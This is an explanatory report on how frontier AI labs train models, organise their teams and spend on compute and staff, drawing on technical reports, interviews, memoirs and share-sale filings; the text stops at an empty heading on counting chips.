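# How Frontier AI Labs Are Built, Reorganised and Staffed, and How New Entrants Catch Up

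## What a frontier AI lab is and what it takes to train a leading model

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry, translate a contract and operate a computer, whereas earlier AI systems usually did one such job. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known labs. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek run others.

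The frontier is the highest capability of any released model at a given date, so it rises whenever a more capable model is released. A lab's lag is how long ago the frontier was at the level of that lab's best model today. An entrant is a new or rebuilt lab that is trying to reach the frontier. How fast it can get there depends on the chips, people and knowledge needed to train a leading model, including knowledge that other labs may not have published.

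### From raw text to a working model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts step by step. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Frontier labs publish little about the process, so the most complete example comes from below the frontier. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the machine time for the 32-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek, which works much nearer the frontier, describes a similar training sequence in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) but gives no timetable.

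Developers begin by gathering and filtering data. The Olmo team assembled 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources, and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from it. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for its largest model and wrote filters to remove templated and machine-generated web pages. This stage can take a lot of human labour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

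Pretraining comes next and uses most of the chips. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and software adjusts its parameters after each batch to reduce its errors. The Olmo team followed this with a short "midtraining" stage on richer maths and code, and another on long documents. Post-training then makes the model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

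| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | Material | Nvidia H100 chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 512, then 1,024 | 9.5 days, then 35 |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs | 512 per run | 1.5 days |
| Long documents | 100 billion tokens | 1,024 | about 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked examples | 256 for each of four trial runs | about 2 days with evaluation |
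| Preference tuning | Pairs of answers | 64 per trial run | 18 hours per set of trials, several days in practice |
| Reinforcement learning | Scored attempts | 224 in the later extension | about 5 days, then 21 more |

The whole sequence, excluding the later extension, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. At the speed the team measured, 1,960 tokens per second per chip, pretraining should have taken roughly 32,500 chip-days, but crashes, restarts and other engineering problems raised that to about 40,700. Frontier labs run the same stage for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so they need engineers who work almost entirely on keeping the machines running together.

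They also need people who can rescue a training run that goes wrong. DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden jumps in the model's error during pretraining, and the jumps returned even after they restarted from an earlier point. Two fixes worked, one of which was to use a slightly older copy of the parameters to choose which parts of the network handle each token. DeepSeek published both fixes but says it doesn't fully understand why they work. An entrant that hit the same fault a year earlier would have had to find them by trial and error.

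Post-training has even less theory behind it. The Olmo team tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment) side by side and kept the best result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says post-training needs only moderate compute but a lot of labour, because people must write examples, design tasks and decide what counts as a good answer, although machine-generated data is reducing that work. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model on their outputs, a technique called distillation. For tasks in which the model uses a computer, DeepSeek built a system that manages hundreds of thousands of isolated virtual computers at once, itself a large software project.

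Reinforcement learning also takes a growing amount of compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts it at about 1.4 million chip-hours in one full development pipeline, or 17% of all compute excluding offline data generation. Most of that compute went to generating the model's attempts rather than adjusting its parameters afterwards.

At every stage, teams score each candidate on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, to decide what to keep. Small experimental models are hard to test this way because they often do no better than chance at maths and code. The Olmo team worked around this by measuring the probability a small model assigned to the correct answer, even when it would not have produced that answer.

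Inference means running a finished model, for customers or the lab's own staff. Its cost grows with use, and models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer need more of it. Labs therefore design models with inference in mind from the start. For example, on a million-token input, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor.

DeepSeek's author list for V4 has about 270 people under research and engineering, ten of whom had already left the company, and about 50 under business and compliance.

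### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds 4. The rule leaves out the computation that depends on the length of the input, which is small for short passages.

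DeepSeek-V4-Pro makes a useful worked case. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, here 49 billion parameters. Those active parameters are the ones to count, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does in its version of the rule. So:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

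Using the total parameter count by mistake would make the estimate 33 times too high. The estimate covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation because the model must generate attempts, and a second copy must often score them, before training adjusts the model. The method in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* gives about 10 operations per parameter for each generated token, instead of the 6 used for pretraining.

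By the same rule, training Olmo 3 32B took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Several governments use this number to decide which labs to regulate. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The law firm Davis Polk notes that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used about a tenth of that threshold, yet DeepSeek judged the model to be only three to six months behind the leaders on reasoning. Defining frontier labs by compute therefore gives a different list from defining them by capability. Capability is the better guide for questions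 about catching up, and compute is one of the things that might explain it.

### Scaling laws

Labs spend so much on compute because a model's error falls predictably as its size, data and compute grow, a regularity called a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues trained many small models and found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, follows a power law. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and multiplying compute by ten, and allocating it well, cut it by about 11%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these returns diminish steeply, with each doubling cutting the loss by only a few per cent. But the pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so a lab could test an idea cheaply and forecast the result of an expensive run.

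The forecast is only as good as the experiments behind it, though, and the first one was off. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Labs duly built enormous models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the loss to a formula with three parts:

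loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the error that no model could avoid, the second term is the penalty for a small model, and the third is the penalty for too little training. Growing N and D in roughly equal proportion gave the lowest loss for a given compute budget. The earlier mistake came partly from using the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which distorted the comparison between short and long runs.

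Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's own Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same amount of compute. The whole gain came from dividing that compute better between model size and training data, and any entrant could use the rule for free once the paper was published.

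Developers now train models on far more data than Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 32B was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. Training a smaller model for longer wastes some compute, but the model costs less to run, and for a lab with many users the savings usually outweigh the waste.

### Research, the final run and inference

A lab uses its compute mainly for final training runs, research and inference. A final training run produces a released model. Research compute covers small experiments, test runs that reduce the risk of the final run, synthetic data generation, and training models that are never released. The rest goes to inference, which means running trained models.

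The final training run is the smaller part of developing a model, though public discussion tends to focus on it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and that final runs took roughly 10% of it. They estimate 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and everything else. If the 10% share still held that year, final runs used roughly a twentieth of OpenAI's compute.

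Experiments take so much compute because a failed final run is so expensive. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab wants to be sure of its methods before it commits to a long pretraining run. Grok 4 may be an example of a lab committing too early. Testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals despite its record size, and some observers suspect that it lacked improvements in method that other labs had already made.

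This is mostly good news for a new entrant. If nine-tenths of development spending goes to finding out what works, a lab that can learn the answers from others should be able to avoid much of that spending. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the three companies they studied. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits the idea, but Z.ai's share does not.

### Who owns the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic are stand-alone companies. They rent nearly all their hardware from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so they depend on investors and paying customers to keep growing. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of large technology firms that own huge numbers of chips but also need them for other work. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use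 most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Having a wealthy parent therefore doesn't guarantee a lab more compute than its independent rivals, and Epoch AI is unsure whether DeepMind had more than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

DeepSeek is an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which gave it money and chips before it had customers. The fourth form is the recent start-up, such as Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines Lab. Well-known researchers founded both after leaving OpenAI, and both began with investors' money and no product. Labs can change form. For example, xAI started as a stand-alone company and is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

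DeepMind started in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group, in 2023. Facebook AI Research started in 2013 and OpenAI in 2015. Former OpenAI staff, including four of the ten people who wrote the first scaling-law paper, founded Anthropic in 2021. xAI and DeepSeek both started in 2023, and Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

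Labs keep secret most of what outsiders would want to know, partly to protect their methods from competitors. Epoch AI could only guess at the training compute for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, based on what it believed about earlier models. It marked the estimate "speculative" and gave a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of four. Errors of that size carry over into any study that relates compute to capability.

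There are also very few labs, so one unusual case can change the result. MiniMax's 23% share for final runs depends heavily on one family of video models whose training cost nobody outside the company knows well. Without those models, Denain and Wu's figure drops to about 12%, about the same as Z.ai's, and the sign of faster catch-up disappears.

Labs rarely change one thing at a time. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model uses 13 billion active parameters per token, compared with 37 billion in the earlier V3.2, yet before post-training it beats V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests. Between the two models, DeepSeek changed the network's design, the method for adjusting parameters and the training data. It attributes the improvement to better architecture, data and training together, but its published results don't show how much each contributed.

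## Accounts from inside: how model-training teams are divided and run

Teams at a frontier lab mostly can't release their work separately, as teams at most software companies can. The lab's main product is a single model, and every team's work ends up in the same set of parameters. Training that improves the model's coding can make it worse at conversation, so someone has to decide whose improvements go in.

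Teams also compete for the same machines. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, that a pretraining run takes up a whole data centre for months. So two groups with rival designs can't both try them at full size.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), thinks this need to combine everything should shape how a lab organises itself. He explains why in a 2025 article in his newsletter Interconnects, *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, which draws on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs. Post-training teams can add improvements almost continuously, but pretraining teams get only a few large runs a year, so an improvement that misses one may wait months.

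### Small core teams

Lambert's main advice is to keep the core modelling team small while the company around it grows, ideally with everyone on the team in one room. The people who choose the final architecture and data need to know what everyone else has found, and he thinks adding more people to that group is close to impossible. It is easier to hire more people to acquire data, write evaluations, fit the model into products, work on its character or make versions for particular customers, because those jobs need little joint design. Large labs often also separate the reasoning team from the rest of post-training.

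He would keep engineers close to the researchers, because the engineers are building tools for the next generation of models and need to know what those models will look like. He would keep long-term research outside the modelling team, whose deadlines for the next model or two would crowd out slower work.

According to McGrew, OpenAI viewed engineers similarly. Even before he joined, it gave researchers and engineers the same title, "member of the technical staff". Many of the people who started OpenAI had come from Google Brain, which drew a sharp line between the two groups. Researchers with doctorates there felt that writing data-processing code was someone else's job, so they understood their own systems less well.

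Most of the failures Lambert describes come from people pushing to include work that doesn't improve the model. Senior directors hold up a release until it includes results from their departments. A manager finds room for a colleague's contribution to avoid conflict. A leader orders a technical bet that the experiments don't support, and because such bets sometimes work, leaders are encouraged to make more of them. Labs can also train too many models at once, put too many people on each, or chase a single benchmark. A lab with these problems can still do plenty of good small-scale research, but it struggles to combine that research into a model.

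As a manager, McGrew sometimes had to ask researchers to give up a project they cared about, or to share credit for a breakthrough they were sure they could reach alone. He attributes much of the difficulty to academic habits, especially fighting over who is first author. OpenAI listed itself as first author on some papers, which worked for a while.

The advice is plausible, but Lambert's evidence for it is partly circular. He infers from the pace of their releases that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google have a healthy culture, then uses that culture to explain why they release good models. He doubts Meta's culture because of the long gaps between its releases. A lab with enough chips might release good models quickly despite poor management, and an observer using this method would still praise its management. His informants are also anonymous, so nobody else can check what they told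 him. A fair test would need descriptions of the labs written before anyone knew which models would succeed.

### Tülu 3 in numbers

Lambert's account of Tülu 3 is more reliable because he worked on the project himself at Ai2. The team developed a new post-training recipe for Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models. More than 20 people, mostly researchers, worked on the project from mid-July 2024 until its release on 21 November. Lambert thinks a team already working on the problem all year would have needed about a month less.

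| Model size | Share of experiments | H100 chips per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | About 80% or more | Usually 8 or 32 | Less than a day |
| 70 billion | About 19% | Usually 32 or 64 | 2 to 3 days |
| 405 billion | A handful of runs | 256 | Several days |

The team experimented on the smallest model that gave a reliable answer. This saved a lot of compute, since a two-day run on 256 chips uses as many chip-days as 64 one-day runs on 8 chips. Results usually carried over to the larger models, which needed gentler training and sometimes less data. Moving the recipe to a different base model was harder than moving it to a larger one, which matters to an entrant that hopes to apply a published recipe to a model it has pretrained itself.

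The project kept between 100 and 600 chips busy throughout. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate used earlier for Olmo 3, that comes to between $0.6 million and $3.7 million. Ai2's whole training sequence for Olmo 3 32B cost $2.75 million at the same rate, so finding a good post-training recipe may have cost as much as training a complete mid-sized model.

The team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, or saved versions of a model. Some were intermediate versions or competitors' models, but hundreds came from separate experimental runs. Scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off, and the team trained many models in the last few weeks. It was trying to improve scores on about ten evaluations. Frontier labs track hundreds, according to Lambert, and nobody has yet settled on a good way to manage that many.

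Compute was the main bottleneck, followed by people willing to persist with data experiments. Lambert guesses that curating data took most of the working hours. *Tulu 3* (2024), the project's technical paper, also puts data curation first among the reasons for its success, ahead of new methods and better infrastructure. Lambert thinks the hardest part was keeping everyone working on one output for months, which takes "extreme isolation" from the organisation's other goals.

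Lambert thought two to four focused engineers could apply the Tülu approach once Ai2 had published it, and that pushing the frontier takes about ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. But even a small team needs a lot of chips, and he advised companies against trying to build a leading model above 7 billion parameters with fewer than 500 H100s.

Lambert says in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 conversation with a former colleague, that work on Olmo 3 soon afterwards strained Ai2's capacity to organise people. The team added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding it around large-scale reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek had done with R1. Olmo 3 came out about ten months after R1. Lambert thinks the simpler recipe also had less room for improvement, though he isn't sure DeepSeek's approach would have suited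 models as small as Ai2's.

### Training specialists separately and merging them

One reader of Lambert's 2025 article wondered whether labs would depend less on their exact structure if teams could build parts of a model in parallel. Some developers now do something close to this in post-training, where separate groups train specialist models and a final stage combines them into one.

Previously, labs often mixed maths, coding and other tasks in one reinforcement learning run. In such runs, gains in one skill come with losses in another, which developers call the "see-saw effect". Each team therefore has a reason to ask for more of its own tasks in the mix.

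The Canadian company Cohere took a different approach in *Command A* (2025). It made six copies of one model and fine-tuned each for a different area, such as code, safety or maths. It then merged the copies' parameters, which was possible because they all started from the same model. Cohere trained six more experts from the merged model with reinforcement learning, merged those, and refined the result. Engineers could change the balance between skills afterwards without further training. Cohere says merging has an organisational benefit as well as a technical one, because it lets contributors work in parallel.

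Merging parameters can damage what a specialist has learned, however, as the developers of a coding model argue in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). In January 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi described another method in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). It has the forbidding name of multi-teacher on-policy distillation, but the steps are fairly simple:

1. Developers fine-tune one general model on worked examples from many areas.
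2. They train specialists separately, mostly with reinforcement learning, in areas such as web search, coding, maths and safety. These are the teachers.
3. The general model, called the student, attempts tasks from every area. Software sends each attempt to the teacher for that area.
4. At each token of the attempt, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

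The last step uses a measure of disagreement called the reverse KL divergence. At each position it is:

sum over possible tokens of p(student) × log[p(student) / p(teacher)]

Suppose there are only two tokens. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and it would be zero if the probabilities matched. The penalty comes from the second token, which has five times the probability under the student that it has under the teacher. Training therefore makes the student less likely to produce tokens that the teacher would rarely produce.

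"On-policy" means the student learns from its own attempts. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers another model, explains that a student that only imitated its teachers' finished answers would get no guidance on what to do after its own mistakes.

Xiaomi claims that its method keeps the strongest teacher's performance in every area. Its own results are more mixed:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
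|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student beat its best teacher on eight of twelve tests, including the maths test cited here. In web research, it made only about a third of the improvement needed to match its teacher, so a web-research team at Xiaomi would still have had grounds to object. Its creative writing got worse, even though the best teacher for that was the student's own earlier version.

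The method still spread quickly. DeepSeek used it for V4 in place of a mixed reinforcement learning stage, and Nvidia used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Solar Open 2 has twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports using only two, one for reasoning and computer tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

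This suits a large organisation because a coding team can choose its own tasks, scoring and schedule, and can measure its progress without waiting for the maths team. If its specialist model fails, the others are unharmed. Developers can replace one teacher without rebuilding the process, and adding teachers adds little work to the merging stage because each attempt goes to only one of them. Each team can also claim a model as its own work, which may ease the arguments over credit that McGrew describes.

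Some of the conflict moves to the merging stage. DeepSeek's formula gives each teacher a weight, usually according to its importance, so someone still has to rank the teams' work. The teams also have to coordinate their timing. Nvidia couldn't simply merge teachers whose training had differed too much, a problem it traced to developing the teachers and student in parallel, so it merged in two rounds. Lambert thought that aligning the teachers with one another could become an organisational nightmare. Some developers prepare the student with extra training on mixed tasks, but *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) points out that they then have to balance the areas against each other again, which separate training was supposed to avoid.

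It is also unclear whether labs need this method. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned training on teachers' answers did just as well, and merging parameters recovered most of the gains. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports less reliable benefits from merging for large language models. Microsoft trained three specialists for its MAI-Thinking-1 model, trained one model to imitate their written solutions, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Timbers, who had seen several complicated recipes collapse when teams changed too much at once, approved of this conservative choice. The Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai described simpler recipes for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, although Lambert warns that labs choose what to describe and may be more alike than their reports suggest.

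All of this happens after pretraining. The specialists usually share a base model, so a lab still has to settle on one architecture and one body of pretraining data. The main bottleneck Lambert describes remains, even if post-training teams can now work more independently.

### Memoirs from OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, a software engineer and start-up founder, joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later. His *Reflections on OpenAI* says the company grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 while he was there. When he first asked about the next quarter's plan, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though OpenAI later introduced one. Researchers acted as "mini-executives", picking their own problems and seeing what came of them. Promising ideas moved from small experiments to larger runs, where most of the work was keeping a huge computer system running.

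This fits Lambert's preference for letting experimental evidence guide decisions. French-Owen also thought good research managers were rare and very valuable because the best could combine many separate efforts into one bigger training run. This points to a more specific bottleneck than team size. A lab might have plenty of ideas and chips but too few people who can see how the ideas fit together.

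Other parts of French-Owen's account fit Lambert's principles less well. Lambert thinks unglamorous work on data is often the most useful, but French-Owen says that problems OpenAI's researchers found boring or considered solved probably didn't get worked on. French-Owen also saw a lot of duplication, including three or four prototypes of Codex, the company's coding agent, and about half a dozen software libraries for the same kind of job. OpenAI stayed at the frontier anyway, so either these habits do less harm than Lambert's principles imply, or OpenAI had enough money and talent to make up for them.

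The team that launched Codex had about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing, and a product manager. They built it in seven weeks. When the team needed help from experienced ChatGPT engineers, two arrived the next day. French-Owen says it also relied on other groups for reinforcement learning, human-made data and computing infrastructure. He worked mainly on a product and learned only at a high level how OpenAI trains large models, so his memoir is better evidence about product teams than about pretraining.

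### Visits to Chinese labs

In spring 2026 Lambert joined a group of writers and researchers who visited most of China's leading labs. He reports in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that students made up a large share of the core contributors. He found them quick to learn new methods, happy to do dull work, and less attached to their own ideas. He thinks this helps because developers often have to shelve one person's excellent work for the sake of the whole model. He had heard a story, which he doesn't vouch for, that a US lab paid a top researcher to stop complaining about being left out of the final model. He had also heard rumours that similar conflicts brought down Meta's Llama organisation.

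Another traveller, writing in the newsletter Interconnected (2026), says many of these "interns" were doctoral students who stayed for one or two years with full access to data, chips and internal systems. Some labs told the group that for every five chips, they used three for research, one for pretraining and one for post-training. Others said they used about half for research. Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that final training runs take a minority of development compute, and these remarks suggest the same is true where chips are especially scarce. The writer deliberately doesn't say which lab gave which figures, so readers can't compare a lab's split with its results.

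The two accounts come from the same trip and often the same conversations, so their agreement adds little evidence. A third traveller warns in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. A commenter on Lambert's article, who claimed to work at one of the labs he named, said that rivalry between Chinese labs was real and that people had probably hidden it from a visitor. The students' reported access is easier to believe than the reported harmony, because a visitor can ask about a concrete arrangement. The accounts don't show whether this access helps Chinese labs catch up, since those labs also differ from American ones in their chips, funding and choice of problems.

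### Testing the small-team claim

A technical report's contributor list is a useful check on these accounts, because the lab has to name the people who did the work. DeepSeek-V4's list at first seems to count against the small-team claim, since it has roughly 270 names under research and engineering, more than ten times the 20 or so people who made Tülu 3.

But Lambert's claim is about the people who make the central modelling decisions, and he says his advice doesn't cover most of a lab's employees. *DeepSeek-V4* lists people alphabetically by first name, with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, unmarked among the W's. The list doesn't show who chose the architecture, trained the specialists or kept the chips running, so the core group could be 10 people or 100. It also includes people who had already left, so it doesn't show how many worked there at any one time.

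The best-documented small teams relied heavily on work done by others. Tülu 3 started with models that Meta had pretrained, and the Codex team used OpenAI's existing models and infrastructure. An entrant that wants to pretrain its own model first has to build or buy what these teams already had. DeepSeek's list is probably a better guide to the staff such an entrant will need, though it shows how many people one lab used, not the minimum needed.

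## Filings and chip estimates: what labs spend on computing and staff

Contributor lists don't show what labs spend, and the best evidence on that comes from the accounts that companies must publish before they sell shares to the public. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, released its prospectus in May, and Anthropic released its own in October. A journalist made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public. These figures are more reliable than the usual leaks, but companies write prospectuses for investors, who mostly want to know about profit and risk. Readers have to infer from them how a lab makes its models.

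### Anthropic's accounts

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US regulators require before a share sale. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added results up to the end of September.

Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile that summarises the amended filing, reports that Anthropic lost $104 billion in nine months. An accounting charge made up $94 billion of that loss. Anthropic had raised money through notes and other instruments that convert into shares, and these gained value as the company did. Accounting rules treat the gain as a cost to the company even though no cash leaves it. The operating loss, which excludes the charge, was $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion.

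Compute is the largest cost. It made up about 56% of Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion |

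The two approximate figures come from splitting the half-year total of $8.9 billion, given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), using Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute for the second quarter. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* takes the series back to 2023, when Anthropic spent $433 million in the whole year. Epoch AI puts growth since then at about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

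Anthropic's spending on compute probably grew faster than its stock of chips in the latest quarter. The company blamed its lower profit margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, about half of its compute spending that quarter. Rental prices for AI chips had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had nearly all of it. The company has committed to about $895 billion in future purchases and leases. It expects to pay $69.8 billion of that in the 12 months after September, which is about 1.8 times its latest annual rate of compute spending. About half the total is due before 2031 and most of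 the rest between 2031 and 2045.

Other published totals are lower. A month before the public filing, Almazora (2026) used a figure of $518 billion in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. The investor Tomasz Tunguz counted $637 billion when the filing appeared, and Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion. New contracts may explain part of the increase, as may different choices about what to include. The $895 billion total covers short-term commitments, leases that haven't started and agreements signed after September.

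Staff numbers are harder to find. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee at the end of the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months was about $35.3 billion, so the per-employee figure implies about 5,300 employees. If that figure used revenue only up to June, the number of employees would be nearer 3,000.

The accounts put only loose limits on what those people cost. Anthropic's operating costs other than compute came to about $7.7 billion in the third quarter. About $2 billion of that went on matching charitable donations, which leaves at most $5.7 billion for wages, share awards, marketing and everything else. Share awards came to at most about $1.1 billion, judging by the gap between the company's reported margin and its adjusted margin, which excludes them.

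### SpaceX, OpenAI and the Chinese labs

SpaceX reports xAI as part of an "AI segment" that also includes the social network X. The segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion, so its costs were about $9.6 billion. More than half of the revenue came from advertising on X, according to the investment newsletter FundaAI. SpaceX and xAI combined in February 2026, and SpaceX recalculated the 2025 figures as if they had been one company all along.

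The segment also spent $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* gives another $7.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026. These sums aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's compute bill, because a company that buys chips spreads their cost over several years of accounts. If SpaceX spread its 2025 purchases over five years, they would add only about $2.5 billion to each year's costs, even though it had already paid the full amount.

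OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13.1 billion, according to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that close to half of the $34 billion, or roughly $17 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of compute and one of its investors. That is in line with separate press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

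The Hong Kong prospectuses give the clearest breakdown of costs. Epoch AI compared them with figures for Anthropic that had leaked to The Information, a technology news site. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research and training compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
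| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Total costs | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Anthropic's filing shows that the leaked revenue figure was about right. The leaked compute figure looks right too, because the filing shows $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which would leave a plausible $2.4 billion for the last three. But Almazora reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion for the year, so total costs must have been above $12.5 billion. The leaked loss excluded depreciation and perhaps other items. If the compute figure is correct, staff and other costs were closer to $6 billion than $3 billion.

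### Compute per employee at a rich and a poor lab

Researchers with more compute can test more ideas, or test them at a larger scale, so compute per employee is a useful comparison. For a lab that publishes its staff cost, the calculation is:

compute per employee = (compute cost / staff cost) × average cost of an employee

MiniMax spent $180 million on compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, or 3.75 times as much on compute as on staff. Assuming its average employee cost $150,000 a year, it spent about $560,000 a year on compute per employee. That figure would be $375,000 if the average employee cost $100,000, and $750,000 if the average were $200,000.

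Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $39.5 billion a year. For a staff of 5,300, that is about $7.4 million per employee, 10 to 20 times the figure at MiniMax.

Part of that gap comes from comparing different years. In the same nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute, 24 times MiniMax's total. Even if Anthropic already had 5,300 employees then, which is unlikely for a company growing so fast, it was spending $1.1 million per employee at an annual rate. So it probably spent at least twice as much per employee as MiniMax in 2025, and may have spent much more.

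MiniMax spent nearly four dollars on compute for every dollar it spent on staff, so it wasn't neglecting compute in favour of salaries. Its problem was the size of its whole budget, and an entrant in the same position can't fix that by hiring fewer people.

### Counting the chips

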